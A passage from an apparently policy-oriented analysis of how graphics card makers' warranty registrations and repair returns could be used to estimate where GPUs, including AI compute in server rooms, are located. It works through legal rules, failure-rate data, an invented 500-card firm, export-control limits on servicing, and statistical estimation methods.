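The uploaded invoice can be more useful than what the owner types. ASUS's *How to provide proof of purchase (India)* requires an invoice showing the serial number, the invoice number, and the dealer's name, address and tax number. An analyst with that invoice can identify the dealer without tracing the card through a distributor. *Warranty Information* from Sparkle, another graphics card brand, requires an invoice with both the customer's address and the billing address. If they differ, the customer's address may be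 a warehouse or server room, and the billing address the head office. The ASUS form has no field for where the card will run or how many cards the owner has, so an invoice for 80 cards may be the only evidence in the file that the owner has more than one.

Gigabyte reserves the right to edit, transfer, void or delete registrations, for example when a receipt is illegible or someone has already used it. Zotac warns European owners that its automatic confirmation e-mail does not necessarily mean the registration is valid. An analyst should ask whether an export includes rejected and deleted registrations, because these may include a bulk buyer's attempts to register many cards against one invoice.

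### Why owners register

The main incentive to register is longer warranty cover. In Europe, Zotac covers GeForce RTX 30-series and newer cards for three years and adds two more if the owner registers within 30 days of purchase. For older series, standard cover is two years and registration adds three. In the US, Zotac's terms give graphics cards three years, with no extension for registering. Other things being equal, registrations should therefore capture a larger share of Zotac cards in Europe than in the US, and a map based on them would overstate Europe's share of the cards.

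Gigabyte's gaming brand, AORUS, offers a fourth year of warranty in Hong Kong to owners who register selected models within 30 days. The Indian retailer Computech Store advertises the same offer for the card in its listing *Gigabyte RTX 5090 Gaming OC 32GB*. XFX lists three years of cover "with registration" for many of its recent cards. Gigabyte also gives registered owners points in a rewards program, which probably appeals more to gamers than to companies with server rooms.

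The 30-day limit makes these registrations prompt but hard to use as evidence of location. Many will date from before the card reached the site where it would finally be used, especially at a firm that orders hardware months before the room is ready. A firm that waits until everything is running may miss the deadline, after which it has no reason to register.

Gigabyte also lets an account register no more than two cards of the same model for extended warranty within a year of purchase. An operator with 100 identical cards would need 50 accounts to get the longer cover for all of them, so the number of cards per account is almost useless for estimating how many cards an owner has. Searching for accounts that share an address, a dealer or an invoice number works better. A dozen accounts with two cards each and the same delivery address could belong to one operator, or to students in a dormitory.

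The wording does not bar owners from registering a third card without the extension, but they have little reason to do so, because Gigabyte tells customers that the ordinary warranty is the same whether or not they register.

### What the law adds

US federal law lets most graphics card makers require registration if they state the requirement in the warranty. The Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, which governs written warranties on consumer products, distinguishes "full" from "limited" warranties. *Use of warranty registration cards* (eCFR, 1977), still in force in August 2026, bars a company that offers a full warranty from making coverage depend on the return of a registration card. The company may offer a registration card as a way to prove the purchase date, as long as it tells buyers that they keep their rights if they can show the date in another reasonable way.

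Card makers generally offer limited warranties, to which that ban doesn't apply. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Owner registration cards* requires a company that makes registration a condition of cover to disclose this in the warranty. If registration appears to be a condition but isn't, the company must disclose that it isn't. So XFX's demand that owners register before opening a ticket is not unlawful merely because it involves registration.

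California gives buyers more protection. Under Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), a registration form must tell buyers that they keep their warranty rights if they don't return it. FindLaw's *California Code, Commercial Code* adds that failing to return a proof-of-purchase form does not by itself make a warranty unenforceable, unless the buyer has waived this protection in writing. The buyer may still have to prove the purchase date.

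These federal rules may still apply when a business buys gaming cards. eCFR's *Interpretations of Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act* (1977) defines a consumer product as a type of product people normally use for personal or household purposes, whatever an individual buyer does with it, so a GeForce card in a server room should still qualify. But the registration rules don't stop a maker from excluding server use from its warranty, so a firm may have the right not to register a card and still have no warranty on it.

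These laws make registration less common, because makers have to tell some buyers that they needn't register, and many of them won't. A missing registration is therefore very weak evidence that a card is not in a place. Claims under consumer law can also leave gaps in the records. Zotac's European warranty leaves buyers' legal rights against the seller intact, and a shop that settles such a claim itself may never give the maker the owner's address.

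### 500 cards for a server room

Suppose an invented firm, Kestrel Analytics, has its office in Hamburg and a server room in Bremen. It buys 500 Zotac, MSI and Gigabyte gaming cards and puts them all in the server room. Most are new cards from German dealers, but 50 Zotac cards come from a rendering studio in Munich that is closing down, and 40 MSI cards come from a trader who imported them from Taiwan without MSI's authorization. The Gigabyte cards are all the same model, which qualifies for an extended warranty.

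| Cards | What Kestrel could register | Name and address in the maker's file |
|---|---|---|
| 200 Gigabyte, new, on one invoice | Two per account for longer cover, though server use voids the warranty | Whoever opens the account, probably at the Hamburg office |
| 150 Zotac, new | All 150 within 30 days, for two extra years | Kestrel, Hamburg |
| 50 Zotac, second-hand | None for extended cover | The studio in Munich, if it registered them |
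| 60 MSI, new | All 60, with no extra cover | Kestrel, Hamburg, if it registers them |
| 40 MSI, parallel imports | Possibly all 40, but MSI offers no cross-region repair | Kestrel, Hamburg, if it registers them |

Kestrel's purchasing manager is busy and registers only the cards that could earn longer cover. She opens one account with each company and enters two Gigabyte cards and 150 Zotac cards. Gigabyte might reject the second card because she used the same invoice for both. At best, the three makers then have 152 of the 500 cards registered to Kestrel, or about 30%. The other 348 are 198 Gigabyte cards, 50 second-hand Zotac cards and 100 MSI cards. If the Munich studio registered its cards, Zotac still lists the 50 second-hand ones at their old address.

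An analyst who sees only Zotac's file would find a large customer in Hamburg. The same customer would look like a gamer with two cards in Gigabyte's file and would not appear in MSI's. Pooling the files helps only a little, because it adds just those two cards to Zotac's. The makers' shipping data would normally trace cards only as far as a distributor, so the dealers' invoices are the best evidence that one firm bought 410 of the cards new.

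Small changes to the story can greatly change the records. The number of registered cards could fall to two if the manager went on holiday and missed Zotac's deadline, or if Kestrel were in Chicago, because she would get no reward for registering under Zotac's US terms. If an integrator had supplied finished servers, the invoices and any registrations for the cards would probably be in the integrator's name.

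None of the registrations lists an address in Bremen. A Bremen address would probably enter a maker's records only when a card broke and someone in the server room gave that address for the return.

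## What a repair return records and how many to expect

A repair return usually gives the maker the best address it has for a card, because whoever sends in a broken card wants a working one back. But returns are rare, because most cards don't break in a given year and many broken cards are never sent back to the maker.

### The steps of a return

The table follows a card that an owner sends directly to the maker. It combines Gigabyte's terms with undated terms from Zotac's Singapore site. Neither company describes its internal steps, so the entries for those steps show what a repair desk would normally record.

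| Step | What happens | Data created |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The owner reports the fault and asks for an RMA number | Name, contact details, date and description of the defect |
| Serial-number check | The maker looks up the card | Warranty status and a link to the shipping data |
| Proof of purchase | The owner sends a dated receipt | Dealer, purchase date, product and price |
| Shipping | The owner sends the card to a service center | Sender's address, carrier and tracking number |
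| Inspection | A technician checks the serial number label and tries to reproduce the fault | Diagnosis and condition of the card |
| Settlement | The maker repairs or replaces the card, or gives a refund | Outcome, delivery address and the serial number of any replacement |

For claims in the extended warranty period, Zotac also asks for the computer's specifications and operating system. An owner who describes a server with eight cards discloses more about the site than any registration form collects. Details like this are likely to be in free text, so an export of only the coded fields would omit them.

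The delivery address is probably the most useful item in the file. A purchasing manager may give the head office as the contact address, but the repaired card has to reach somebody who will install it. The carrier may also know where it collected the broken card. Gigabyte tells customers to keep the transport receipt and to seek compensation from the carrier if a parcel is lost on its way to be repaired.

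Some returns end without a repair. Gigabyte repairs a card only if its service center can reproduce the fault, and a card that crashes after ten hours of AI work may run perfectly for an hour on a test bench. The technician would then send it back with no fault found. That record is little help in judging reliability, but analysts should keep it because its address is as useful as one from any other return. They should also count cards rather than claims, since Gigabyte covers a repaired card for at least 90 days and the same card can come back twice in a few months.

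### Where the owner's address is lost

Under Zotac's Singapore terms, claims in the three-year standard period go through the seller. Only an original buyer who registered the card can claim directly from Zotac, and only during the two-year extension that follows. Where these terms apply, most of the owners' addresses that Zotac gets from repair returns will therefore be for cards in their fourth or fifth year.

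When a distributor makes the claim, the record may contain even less about the card's owner. The warranty in Zotac's terms of sale for trade customers covers only the company that bought from Zotac, not that company's own customers. Zotac can settle a claim by crediting the purchase price, and its file might then contain only a serial number, the distributor's name and the credit.

EU law also directs claims to shops. Under the Sale of Goods Directive of 2019, the seller is liable to a consumer for defects that were present at delivery and appear within two years. A shop can refund the buyer and then recover its money from the distributor without telling the distributor or the maker who the buyer was. The directive protects only consumers, so a company that buys 100 cards for a server room depends on its contract and national law, but it may well go back to the dealer anyway.

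Some shops offer to handle returns for their customers. The Swiss online retailer Digitec Galaxus handles communication with the manufacturer and transport of the goods for customers who claim within the two-year statutory period, according to its *Details on the warranty score and return rate*. The manufacturer may then receive hundreds of returns from Galaxus without knowing which Swiss town each card came from.

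PC builders create a similar problem, because they find faulty cards before any customer has used them. Puget Systems, an American workstation builder, tests parts during assembly and keeps RMA records for parts that fail there or at customers' sites. It caught more than three-quarters of its motherboard failures in its factory, but it doesn't give the equivalent figure for graphics cards. A builder that saves up its faulty cards and returns twenty in one box could look like the operator of a large site. For cards that failed after delivery, an investigator can look for the customers in the builder's sales records.

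### When the owner gets a different card

Gigabyte may replace a broken card with a new or refurbished one, and Nvidia may do the same if it can't repair one of its own cards. The replacement has a different serial number. Suppose Halden, the invented board partner, receives card A from an owner in Vilnius and sends the owner card B instead. Halden then repairs card A and, six months later, sends it to an owner in Lisbon to replace another broken card.

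If Halden recorded only the serial numbers of the cards it received, its file still lists card A in Vilnius and card B in Halden's warehouse, although card B is now running in Vilnius. If the Vilnius owner later registers card B, an analyst could count two cards at an address that has one. Halden can prevent these errors by recording both serial numbers in each exchange and the dates the cards left and arrived.

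The model can also change, because Zotac's terms count a newer model as a replacement. If the operator gets a refund instead, the card leaves the site without a replacement, and the operator may spend the money on another brand. Gigabyte's terms allow a refund in proportion to the remaining warranty when the warranty is nearly over and Gigabyte can't repair or replace the card.

The high price of memory in 2026 could change how often makers choose each outcome. Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026), an article in a trade newsletter, reports that memory prices quadrupled between mid-2025 and early 2026 and predicts that GPU repairs will cost more as a result. It also reports that Nvidia's warranty claim payments rose from $81 million in 2024 to $894 million in 2025.

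Most of that increase probably didn't come from gaming cards. Nvidia (2026) attributes the additions to its warranty liability primarily to the segment that includes data-center products, in its accounts for the quarter to April 26, 2026. It paid $189 million on claims that quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier but far below the $511 million that Warranty Week lists for the last quarter of 2025. Warranty Week also puts Nvidia's warranty reserve at $8.22 billion, apparently by adding up four quarter-end balances. Nvidia's own figure for January 2026 is $2.8 billion.

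These figures all measure cost, and they don't show that makers have switched from replacing cards to repairing or refunding them. Expensive memory could lead makers to repair more boards, which would keep the original serial numbers in use, or to offer partial refunds if those are cheaper. Owners also have more reason to claim when a new card costs more. An analyst working with 2026 records should ask the maker for quarterly counts of repairs, replacements and refunds before comparing those records with earlier years.

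### The expected number of claims

A simple formula gives the number of useful claims that a site should produce:

**expected claims per year = cards × failure rate × claim share**

The failure rate is the share of cards in use that break in a year. The claim share is the share of those failures that the maker records with the owner's location. For example, 100 cards with a failure rate of 2% and a claim share of 50% should produce 100 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1 claim a year.

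If each card has a 1% chance of producing a claim in a given year, sites with 100 cards will average one claim a year. If the cards also fail independently, the chance that a site produces no claims that year is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. Real failures are less independent, because one bad power supply or broken air conditioner can damage several cards in a week. A site may therefore produce no claims for two years and then five at once.

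### Failure rates of consumer cards

Puget Systems published some of the best recent figures on graphics card failures in *Most Reliable Hardware of 2025* (2026). It recorded failure rates of 0.25% for Nvidia's Founders Edition GeForce cards, 0.40% for ASUS cards and 0.45% for PNY cards. It did not publish how many cards it sold, and ASUS cards made up only a small part of its video card sales.

These rates are probably low for the market as a whole, because Puget reported only its most reliable brands and avoids products that have done badly in the past. But it also counts some faults that an ordinary owner or a manufacturer would not, including those it catches in its own workshop. Single models can also be much worse than the rest of their family. Puget had only one failure among its professional Blackwell cards once it excluded the RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition, which it called a "glaring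 exception". An operator who fills a room with one model could therefore see a failure rate far from the family's average.

Galaxus publishes a warranty score, which is the percentage of a brand's products for which it processes a warranty claim within two years. PC Guide's *Warranty & return rate stats reveal which GPU brands are the most reliable* gives scores of 0.1% for Nvidia's Founders Edition and 1.9% for Acer. Galaxus shows a score only for brands with more than 300 comparable sales. It doesn't fully disclose its sales totals, as Tom's Hardware's *Swiss Retailer Stats Reveal Which GPU Brand Has the Highest Failure Rates* noted about an earlier set of figures. One claim among 300 cards would be 0.33%, so a score that rounds to 0.1% requires at least 667 cards if there was any claim.

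Galaxus bases its score on only the last 24 months of data, so halving the score may not give an annual rate. If it sold Acer's cards evenly over that time, the average card would be a year old, and 1.9% would be close to an annual rate. If it followed every card for two full years, the annual rate would be nearer 1%. The score also counts claims that reached Galaxus rather than broken cards, so multiplying it by a claim share would partly correct twice for owners who never claimed.

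Return rates are a poor substitute for warranty claim rates, because many people send back cards that work. Galaxus customers returned 11.3% of Acer's cards, six times the share with a warranty claim. TechRadar's *AMD 5000 series GPUs are returned more often by customers* has the largest samples, from the German retailer Mindfactory, but the cards date from around 2020.

| Data | What it counts | Rate | Sample |
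|---|---|---|---|
| Puget Systems, 2025 | Failures in the workshop and at customers' sites | 0.25% to 0.45% for the three best brands | Not published |
| Galaxus warranty score | Warranty claims within two years | 0.1% (Founders Edition) to 1.9% (Acer) | More than 300 cards per brand |
| Galaxus return rate | Returns for any reason within a year | 11.3% (Acer) | More than 150 cards per brand |
| Mindfactory, Nvidia cards | Returns | 2.1% | 1,607 of 76,280 |
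| Mindfactory, AMD cards | Returns | 3.3% | 1,452 of 44,100 |

This evidence is consistent with an annual failure rate of 0.25% to 2% for cards in ordinary PCs. None of it separates out gaming cards that run AI software day and night.

### Failure rates in data centers

The best-known data-center figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 language model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of up to 16,384 H100s. Meta attributes 58.7% of them, or about 246, to GPU problems, but the entries in the GPU category of its table of causes add up to 268, or 64%.

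The discrepancy comes from one entry, in which Meta lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, although 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The counts for all causes add up to 419, while the percentages add up to only about 95%, so the mistake is probably in the percentage. A count of 268 means that GPU problems interrupted training about 11 times per 100 GPUs per year.

Meta has since reported a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Faults in the GPUs' memory, computing circuits and temperature control caused 214 of the 678 interruptions. If each server held eight GPUs, these faults caused about 3 interruptions per 100 GPUs per year. The true number is somewhat higher, because some of the 122 interruptions from PCIe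 devices (parts that plug into the server's main board) also involved GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the fall in computing faults to earlier work on specific faults and to the quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs.

Smaller sites don't necessarily have fewer problems per GPU. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failure events in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs, or about 22 per 100 GPUs per year from all causes. The equivalent figures for Meta's clusters are about 17 in 2024 and 10 in 2026. With only 17 events, though, the small cluster's rate is very uncertain.

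A training job can be interrupted without any GPU being broken. All the GPUs in a large job work in step, so one error can stop thousands of them, and the operator notices faults that a gamer would dismiss as a crash. According to *Leto* (2026), a memory error can end the program running on a GPU, but the GPU can then run a replacement program without a reset. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and restarting the training processes resolved 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. A single bad machine can also cause many interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers.

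The number of GPUs returned to the maker must therefore be lower than the number of interruptions, but these sources don't give it. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many repairs left to the vendor. That would be very high for individual GPUs, so it may be the share of whole servers with any fault, which is a much broader measure.

Gaming cards lack the high-bandwidth memory that caused most of the GPU faults in Meta's newer job, but their makers didn't design them for years of continuous load in a rack. For such cards, 1% to 5% a year seems a sensible range. This is a judgment from imperfect comparisons, and one month of maintenance records from a similar site would give a better estimate.

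### How many claims Kestrel would make

Kestrel Analytics, the invented firm with 500 gaming cards in a Bremen server room, illustrates how few cards lead to repair returns. Suppose 2% of its cards fail each year and the dealers handle Zotac claims for the first three years. The claim shares below are assumptions. They are low for Gigabyte because server use voids its warranty, and for MSI's parallel imports because MSI offers no cross-region repair.

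| Cards | Failures per year | Assumed claim share | Expected claims per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Gigabyte, new | 4.0 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 150 Zotac, new | 3.0 | 10% | 0.30 |
| 50 Zotac, second-hand | 1.0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 60 MSI, new | 1.2 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 40 MSI, parallel imports | 0.8 | 10% | 0.08 |
| **All 500** | **10.0** | **15%** | **1.48** |

If ten cards break in a year, the three makers together can expect one or two claims that include a location for Kestrel, and there is about a 23% chance that they get none. MSI made only a fifth of the cards but can expect nearly half of the claims. Even a successful claim may have the Hamburg office as its address, so the makers might not get a record of Bremen for years.

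Kestrel's warranty claims on its Zotac cards should become more useful as evidence after the third year, when the owner of a registered card deals with Zotac directly. But by then Kestrel may have replaced the cards with faster ones.

A smaller site could easily never appear in repair records. Forty-one RTX 5090s would just exceed the draft treaty's memory limit, if gaming cards count toward it. With the same failure rate and overall claim share, they would produce about 0.12 claims a year, or one every eight years, which is longer than the warranty on any of these cards. A site of 16 H100s, the size Rahman modeled, would have between 0.5 and 1.8 GPU-related interruptions a year at Meta's two rates, and fewer returns.

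### Independent repair in China

The claim share is practically zero for some GPUs, however often they break. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a July 2025 Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes about a dozen small companies in China that repair advanced Nvidia GPUs. That estimate came from two firms in Shenzhen that mostly repair H100s, which US authorities banned from sale in China before their launch.

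One of the two firms had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. Its owners then set up a separate company, which repairs up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and has a test room with space for 256 servers. It charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU. The other firm had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them. It could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10% of each GPU's original price. The work includes replacing fans and other broken parts, and diagnosing faults in circuit boards and memory.

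These volumes are what the firms say they can handle, and not all of their customers' GPUs were smuggled. The A100, which they also repair, was on sale in China for more than two years before the ban. Buying, selling and repairing Nvidia GPUs is legal in China, but the US banned supplying the H100 there before it launched, so a market for H100 repairs is good evidence that a substantial number got in despite the ban. Industry sources told Reuters that some of these GPUs had run around the clock for years and were failing more often.

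Nvidia's warranty records contain none of these repairs. In other countries Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU that is still under warranty, but it cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China. The repair shops presumably know who their customers are and could read the serial numbers, but they have strong reasons to keep that information from both governments.

### The US rule against servicing smuggled goods

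General Prohibition Ten of the US Export Administration Regulations is the rule that most directly bars such repairs. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the regulations, summarizes it as a ban on proceeding with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The full wording, which GW Thompson Law quotes, covers selling, buying, storing, using and transporting the item, "or otherwise service" it. A company that knows someone exported a card illegally therefore can't repair it, even if the card is under warranty and the current owner bought it in good faith.

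The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so a company can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. Those signs are most likely to appear in the serial-number check. If Halden's shipping data place an RTX 5090 in Poland and the owner wants it returned to Shenzhen, Halden has good reason to stop and ask how it got there. MSI's refusal to service RTX 5090s in China is consistent with this rule, although its regional warranty would be enough to explain it.

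A card that reached China lawfully can also be hard to service, because sending a replacement there is a new export that may need its own license. US rules include an exception for some replacement parts, but according to eCFR, companies can't use it to stock spares abroad unless they are replenishing spares that were authorized with the original equipment. Owners who know this have little reason to contact the maker.

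A warranty request from a Chinese address does not prove smuggling. Since February 2026 the US government has licensed small shipments of Nvidia's H200 to particular customers in China, though Nvidia had earned no revenue from them by late April. If those GPUs arrive and one breaks, the maker would need to check whether its serial number belongs to a licensed shipment before concluding anything from the address.

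## Estimating how many cards the records miss

To estimate how many cards are in use from a maker's records, an analyst needs to know what share of owners register their cards and what share of failures are reported to the maker with a location. No graphics card maker appears to publish either figure, and Warranty Week tracks only what GPU companies spend on warranties.

A maker can calculate its registration rate by dividing registered cards by cards shipped, so an analyst with access to the maker should ask for the rate by model and region. Other analysts have to use registration rates from other products.

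### Registration rates for other products

Registration rates are best measured for child car seats. Since March 1993, US makers have had to attach a postage-paid registration card to every seat, where the owner has to handle it before buckling in a child. In *Evaluation of Child Safety Seat Registration*, Walz (2002) calculated from makers' production and registration counts that owners registered 27% of seats from 1996 to 2000, compared with less than 3% before the rule.

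CPSC's *Staff Report to Congress Pursuant to Section 104(d)* (2016) covers strollers, cribs and other infant products, which also come with registration cards. Only 16 of the 37 firms that CPSC contacted replied, and CPSC did not design the exercise to represent the whole industry. The most recent measurements come from *Trials to increase rates of consumer product registration* (2023), a study of household appliances that Kantar Public ran for the UK's product safety office. Its figures in the table are for appliances with the makers' usual registration materials.

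| Product | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Various US products, before 1993 | Warranty cards returned, as CPSC reported to the car seat regulator | 7% to 10% |
| Chain saws, US, before 1993 | Registration cards returned | About 40% with postage paid, 20% to 30% without |
| Car seats, US, 1996–2000 | All registrations, from makers' data | 27% |
| Infant products, US, recalled 2010–2015 | All registrations, averaged over 18 recalls | 13% (range 1% to 45%) |
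| Whirlpool tumble dryers, UK, 2021 | Online registrations only | 21% |
| Beko refrigerators and washing machines, UK, 2021 | Online registrations only | 5% |

The UK rates are too low because they leave out telephone registrations. The company that handles registration for both brands says these make up about 60% of the total. If that share were the same for each brand, the full rates would be about 52% for Whirlpool and 14% for Beko.

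Surveys are a less reliable guide to registration rates than makers' data. In Walz's survey, 62% of car seat owners said they had registered, more than twice the rate in the makers' data. Walz suspects that people who register are also more willing to answer surveys, and that some respondents were wrong about having registered. Safe Kids (2015), a child safety organization, also relied on parents' reports and put the share of families who return the registration card at 42%. If most gamers in a poll say they register their graphics cards, the true rate is probably a good deal lower.

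Graphics card buyers have no safety reason to register, which pushes the rate down compared with these products, but some can get a longer warranty by registering, which pushes it up. Where registering doesn't extend the warranty, the closest comparison seems to be the old figure of 7% to 10% for ordinary warranty cards. Where it does, 20% to 50% is plausible. Both ranges are guesses, and the rate could change between lots if the maker changes what it puts in the box. When Beko's materials included a government message that registration was vital for safety updates, online registrations rose from 5% to 11%, although the two groups of appliances weren't perfectly matched.

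These rates are also averages over thousands of households that decide separately whether to register their cards. In a server room, one purchasing manager may decide for every card, so the rate there could easily be 0% or 100%. A consumer registration rate can help estimate the number of cards in Poland, but it is almost useless for a single building.

Registered addresses also go out of date. Walz used US census data to estimate that 77% of families with small children would still live at the same address after one year, and 46% after three. Allowing for seats that had changed hands, car seat makers could reach only 10% to 13% of all owners after three years. Businesses probably move less often than young families, but they may move their cards without moving offices.

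A graphics card maker may have other lists that include owners who never registered. According to CPSC, in the 12 recalls where every product came with a registration card, customers returned 12% of the registration cards, but firms tried to contact 34% of buyers directly. Most of the firms could also use sales or customer service databases. An analyst should therefore ask the maker for its online store orders and support tickets as well as its registrations.

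### How large the claim share could be

The European Commission's *Consumer market study on the functioning of legal and commercial guarantees* (2015) gives a rough ceiling for the claim share. In its survey, consumers took action on 84% of the problems they had with recent purchases, and on 88% of problems with laptops and tablets. The rate for all products fell to 78% when the problem appeared more than a year after purchase. These rates are only a ceiling because taking action includes going back to the shop, and many of those complaints never reach the maker.

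The claim share is easier to estimate in parts. Suppose owners act on 88% of failures, half of those cases reach the maker, and the maker has the owner's location on file for 90% of those. The claim share is then 0.88 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 40%. The 88% comes from a survey, but the other two numbers are assumptions that a maker's repair desk could replace with real ones.

It seems reasonable to estimate that 10% to 60% of failures under warranty appear in the maker's repair records. The high end suits brands that deal directly with owners, and the low end suits cards whose claims go through shops or whose use voids the warranty. The share is close to zero for cards the maker refuses to service and for most cards out of warranty. It may also fall before the warranty ends. Wu (2011) argues in *Warranty claim analysis considering human factors* that owners often don't bother to claim for a product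 that is old, cheap or obsolete, and that unreported failures may therefore become more common as products age.

### Turning claims into cards

Rearranging the expected-claims formula gives an estimate of the number of cards:

**cards = claims per year ÷ (failure rate × claim share)**

Suppose a maker receives 30 claims a year from one city. With a failure rate of 3% a year and a claim share of 60%, the city has about 30 ÷ (0.03 × 0.6) ≈ 1,700 of the maker's cards. With a claim share of 10%, it has about 10,000. The table also covers failure rates from 1% to 5%.

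| Failure rate | Claim share 10% | Claim share 30% | Claim share 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30,000 cards | 10,000 cards | 5,000 cards |
| 3% | 10,000 cards | 3,300 cards | 1,700 cards |
| 5% | 6,000 cards | 2,000 cards | 1,000 cards |

The same 30 claims could therefore come from 1,000 cards or 30,000. Chance adds much less uncertainty. If cards fail independently, 30 claims in a year are consistent with a long-run average of roughly 20 to 43. At a 3% failure rate and a 60% claim share, that range corresponds to between 1,100 and 2,400 cards. Collecting another year of claims would narrow the range but would not correct an error in the claim share.

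A maker can calculate the combined effect of the failure rate and the claim share instead of guessing each one. Suppose Halden, the invented board partner, has 50,000 cards under warranty in Europe and in one year receives 600 claims that include a location. That is a rate of 1.2%, which equals the failure rate multiplied by the claim share. Thirty claims from one city that year would then suggest 2,500 cards there. This is the best simple method for a city of ordinary owners, but it can be very inaccurate for a server room, where cards may break more often and the operator may claim for a smaller share of failures.

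### Known faults in warranty data

Statisticians who use warranty claims to study reliability have listed the faults that make such data misleading, and several of these faults affect a count of cards.

One reason the records miss cards is delay. Wu's *A review on coarse warranty data and analysis* distinguishes the time a maker takes to verify a claim and enter it in the database from the time an owner waits before reporting a failure. The maker's delay is usually less than three months, so an analyst can deal with it by ending the count three months before the data export. The owner's delay is harder to correct because the maker may never learn when the product failed. Some owners put up with a minor fault until the warranty is about to expire. A burst of claims from cards that are 35 months old may therefore be due to a three-year warranty nearing its end rather than a problem in a server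 room.

Another problem is that makers usually don't know when a product went into use unless it comes back. Ye and Ng (2014), in *On analysis of incomplete field failure data*, set out what this hides. Let *X* be the time between shipment and sale, *T* the time between sale and failure, *τ* the length of the warranty, and *T*<sub>0</sub> the time between shipment and the analysis. The maker sees a failure only if

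*X* + *T* < *T*<sub>0</sub> and *T* < *τ*.

For example, a card with a 36-month warranty might fail 20 months after its sale, and the maker might analyze the data 24 months after shipping it. If the card spent 3 months in a shop, it failed 23 months after shipment and is in the data. If it spent 6 months there, it won't fail until month 26, and the maker can't tell it from a card still in a warehouse.

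Ye and Ng start with a guess about typical shelf times and lifetimes, fill in the missing values at random to fit that guess, re-estimate both from the completed data, and repeat the process about a thousand times. The method worked well in simulations with batches of 200 products. It assumes that every owner whose product fails under warranty files a claim immediately, so it can correct for shelf time but can't be used to estimate how many failures went unreported.

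Ignoring shelf time makes the estimate too low. If a city's cards shipped a year ago but spent three months in shops, owners have used them for only nine months. Thirty claims in nine months imply a third more cards than thirty claims in a year.

Claims for cards that aren't broken have the opposite effect. According to Wu's review, repairers find no fault in an average of 45% of reported service faults in electronic products. If that applied to the 30 claims, only 16 or 17 would be real failures, and the estimate at a 3% failure rate and a 60% claim share would drop from 1,700 to about 900. Some of these cards probably have faults that appear only occasionally, so excluding them all would make the estimate too low. The analyst should at least check whether the failure rate in the formula includes no-fault claims. Wu also suggests that more than 10% of claims may be due to misuse, fraud or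 misunderstanding, but the only figure he cites for this comes from an insurer's statement about fraudulent insurance claims.

### Weighting by the chance of being recorded

If some cards are more likely than others to enter the records, an analyst can correct for this by weighting each recorded card by one divided by its chance of being recorded. Suppose owners register 40% of Halden's cards in Germany, where registration extends the warranty, and 10% in the US, where it brings no benefit. Halden has 400 registrations from Germany and 100 from the US, so the unweighted records would suggest four times as many cards in Germany. With weighting, each German registration counts as 2.5 cards and each American one as 10, so the estimate is about 1,000 cards in each country.

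The analyst could estimate those percentages with the kind of follow-up study Wu describes, in which a maker randomly samples products that have not failed and learns about their use through surveys, reply cards or inspections. Halden, for example, could draw 500 serial numbers at random from its shipping data and ask its dealers to contact the buyers.

Weighting fails when a card's chance of being recorded depends on how it is used, which is what the analyst is trying to find out. Suppose a region has 1,000 Halden cards, 800 in home PCs and 200 in one server room. Home users register 30% of their cards, and the server room's operator registers 2%.

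| | Real cards | Registered | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home PCs | 800 | 240 | 984 |
| Server room | 200 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | 244 | 1,000 |

Halden knows that owners registered 244 of the 1,000 cards it shipped to the region, so it gives each registration a weight of about 4.1. The total is exactly right, but the estimate for the server room is 16 cards instead of 200. The four server room registrations should each have had a weight of 50, but Halden could apply that weight only if it knew what the cards were for. If the operator had registered none, the estimate for the server room would be zero whatever weight Halden used. A follow-up survey may not help either, since an operator who avoids the maker is also likely to ignore its questions.

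### Estimating a total from two lists

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two lists. Ecologists, for example, estimate fish populations by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch has marks.

For graphics cards, the lists could be registrations and repair claims. Suppose a maker has 2,000 registered cards in a country and has received claims for 600 cards there, of which 300 are also registered. Half of the cards with claims are registered. If the same is true of all the maker's cards in the country, the total is 2,000 × 600 ÷ 300 = 4,000. The two lists together cover 2,300 different cards (2,000 + 600 − 300), so an estimated 1,700 are missing from both.

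The method is useful when the failure rate and claim share are guesses, because it needs neither. But it assumes that registered cards are no more likely than others to produce a claim, which is probably false. Someone who registered a card has an account, can probably find the invoice, and may have a longer warranty. If registered cards are twice as likely to produce a claim, the same lists fit a total of 6,000 cards. The 2,000 registered cards would have a 15% chance of a claim and the 4,000 unregistered cards a 7.5% chance, so each group would produce 300 claims. If registered cards are four times as likely, the total is 10,000.

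The method is useless if owners have to register before they can claim, as XFX's North American customers do. PC Gamer's *EVGA removes ‘Guest RMA’ option, but still warrants second-hand purchases* reports that EVGA's US site stopped accepting repair requests without registration. Under such a rule, every card with a claim is registered, so the overlap is 600 and the formula gives 2,000 × 600 ÷ 600 = 2,000, which is just the number of registrations. An analyst should therefore find out when the maker introduced such a rule and use only registrations that owners made before their card broke.

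The estimate also leaves out cards whose owners never register them or make warranty claims. If the country had another 3,000 such cards in server rooms, neither list would change and the estimate would still be 4,000.

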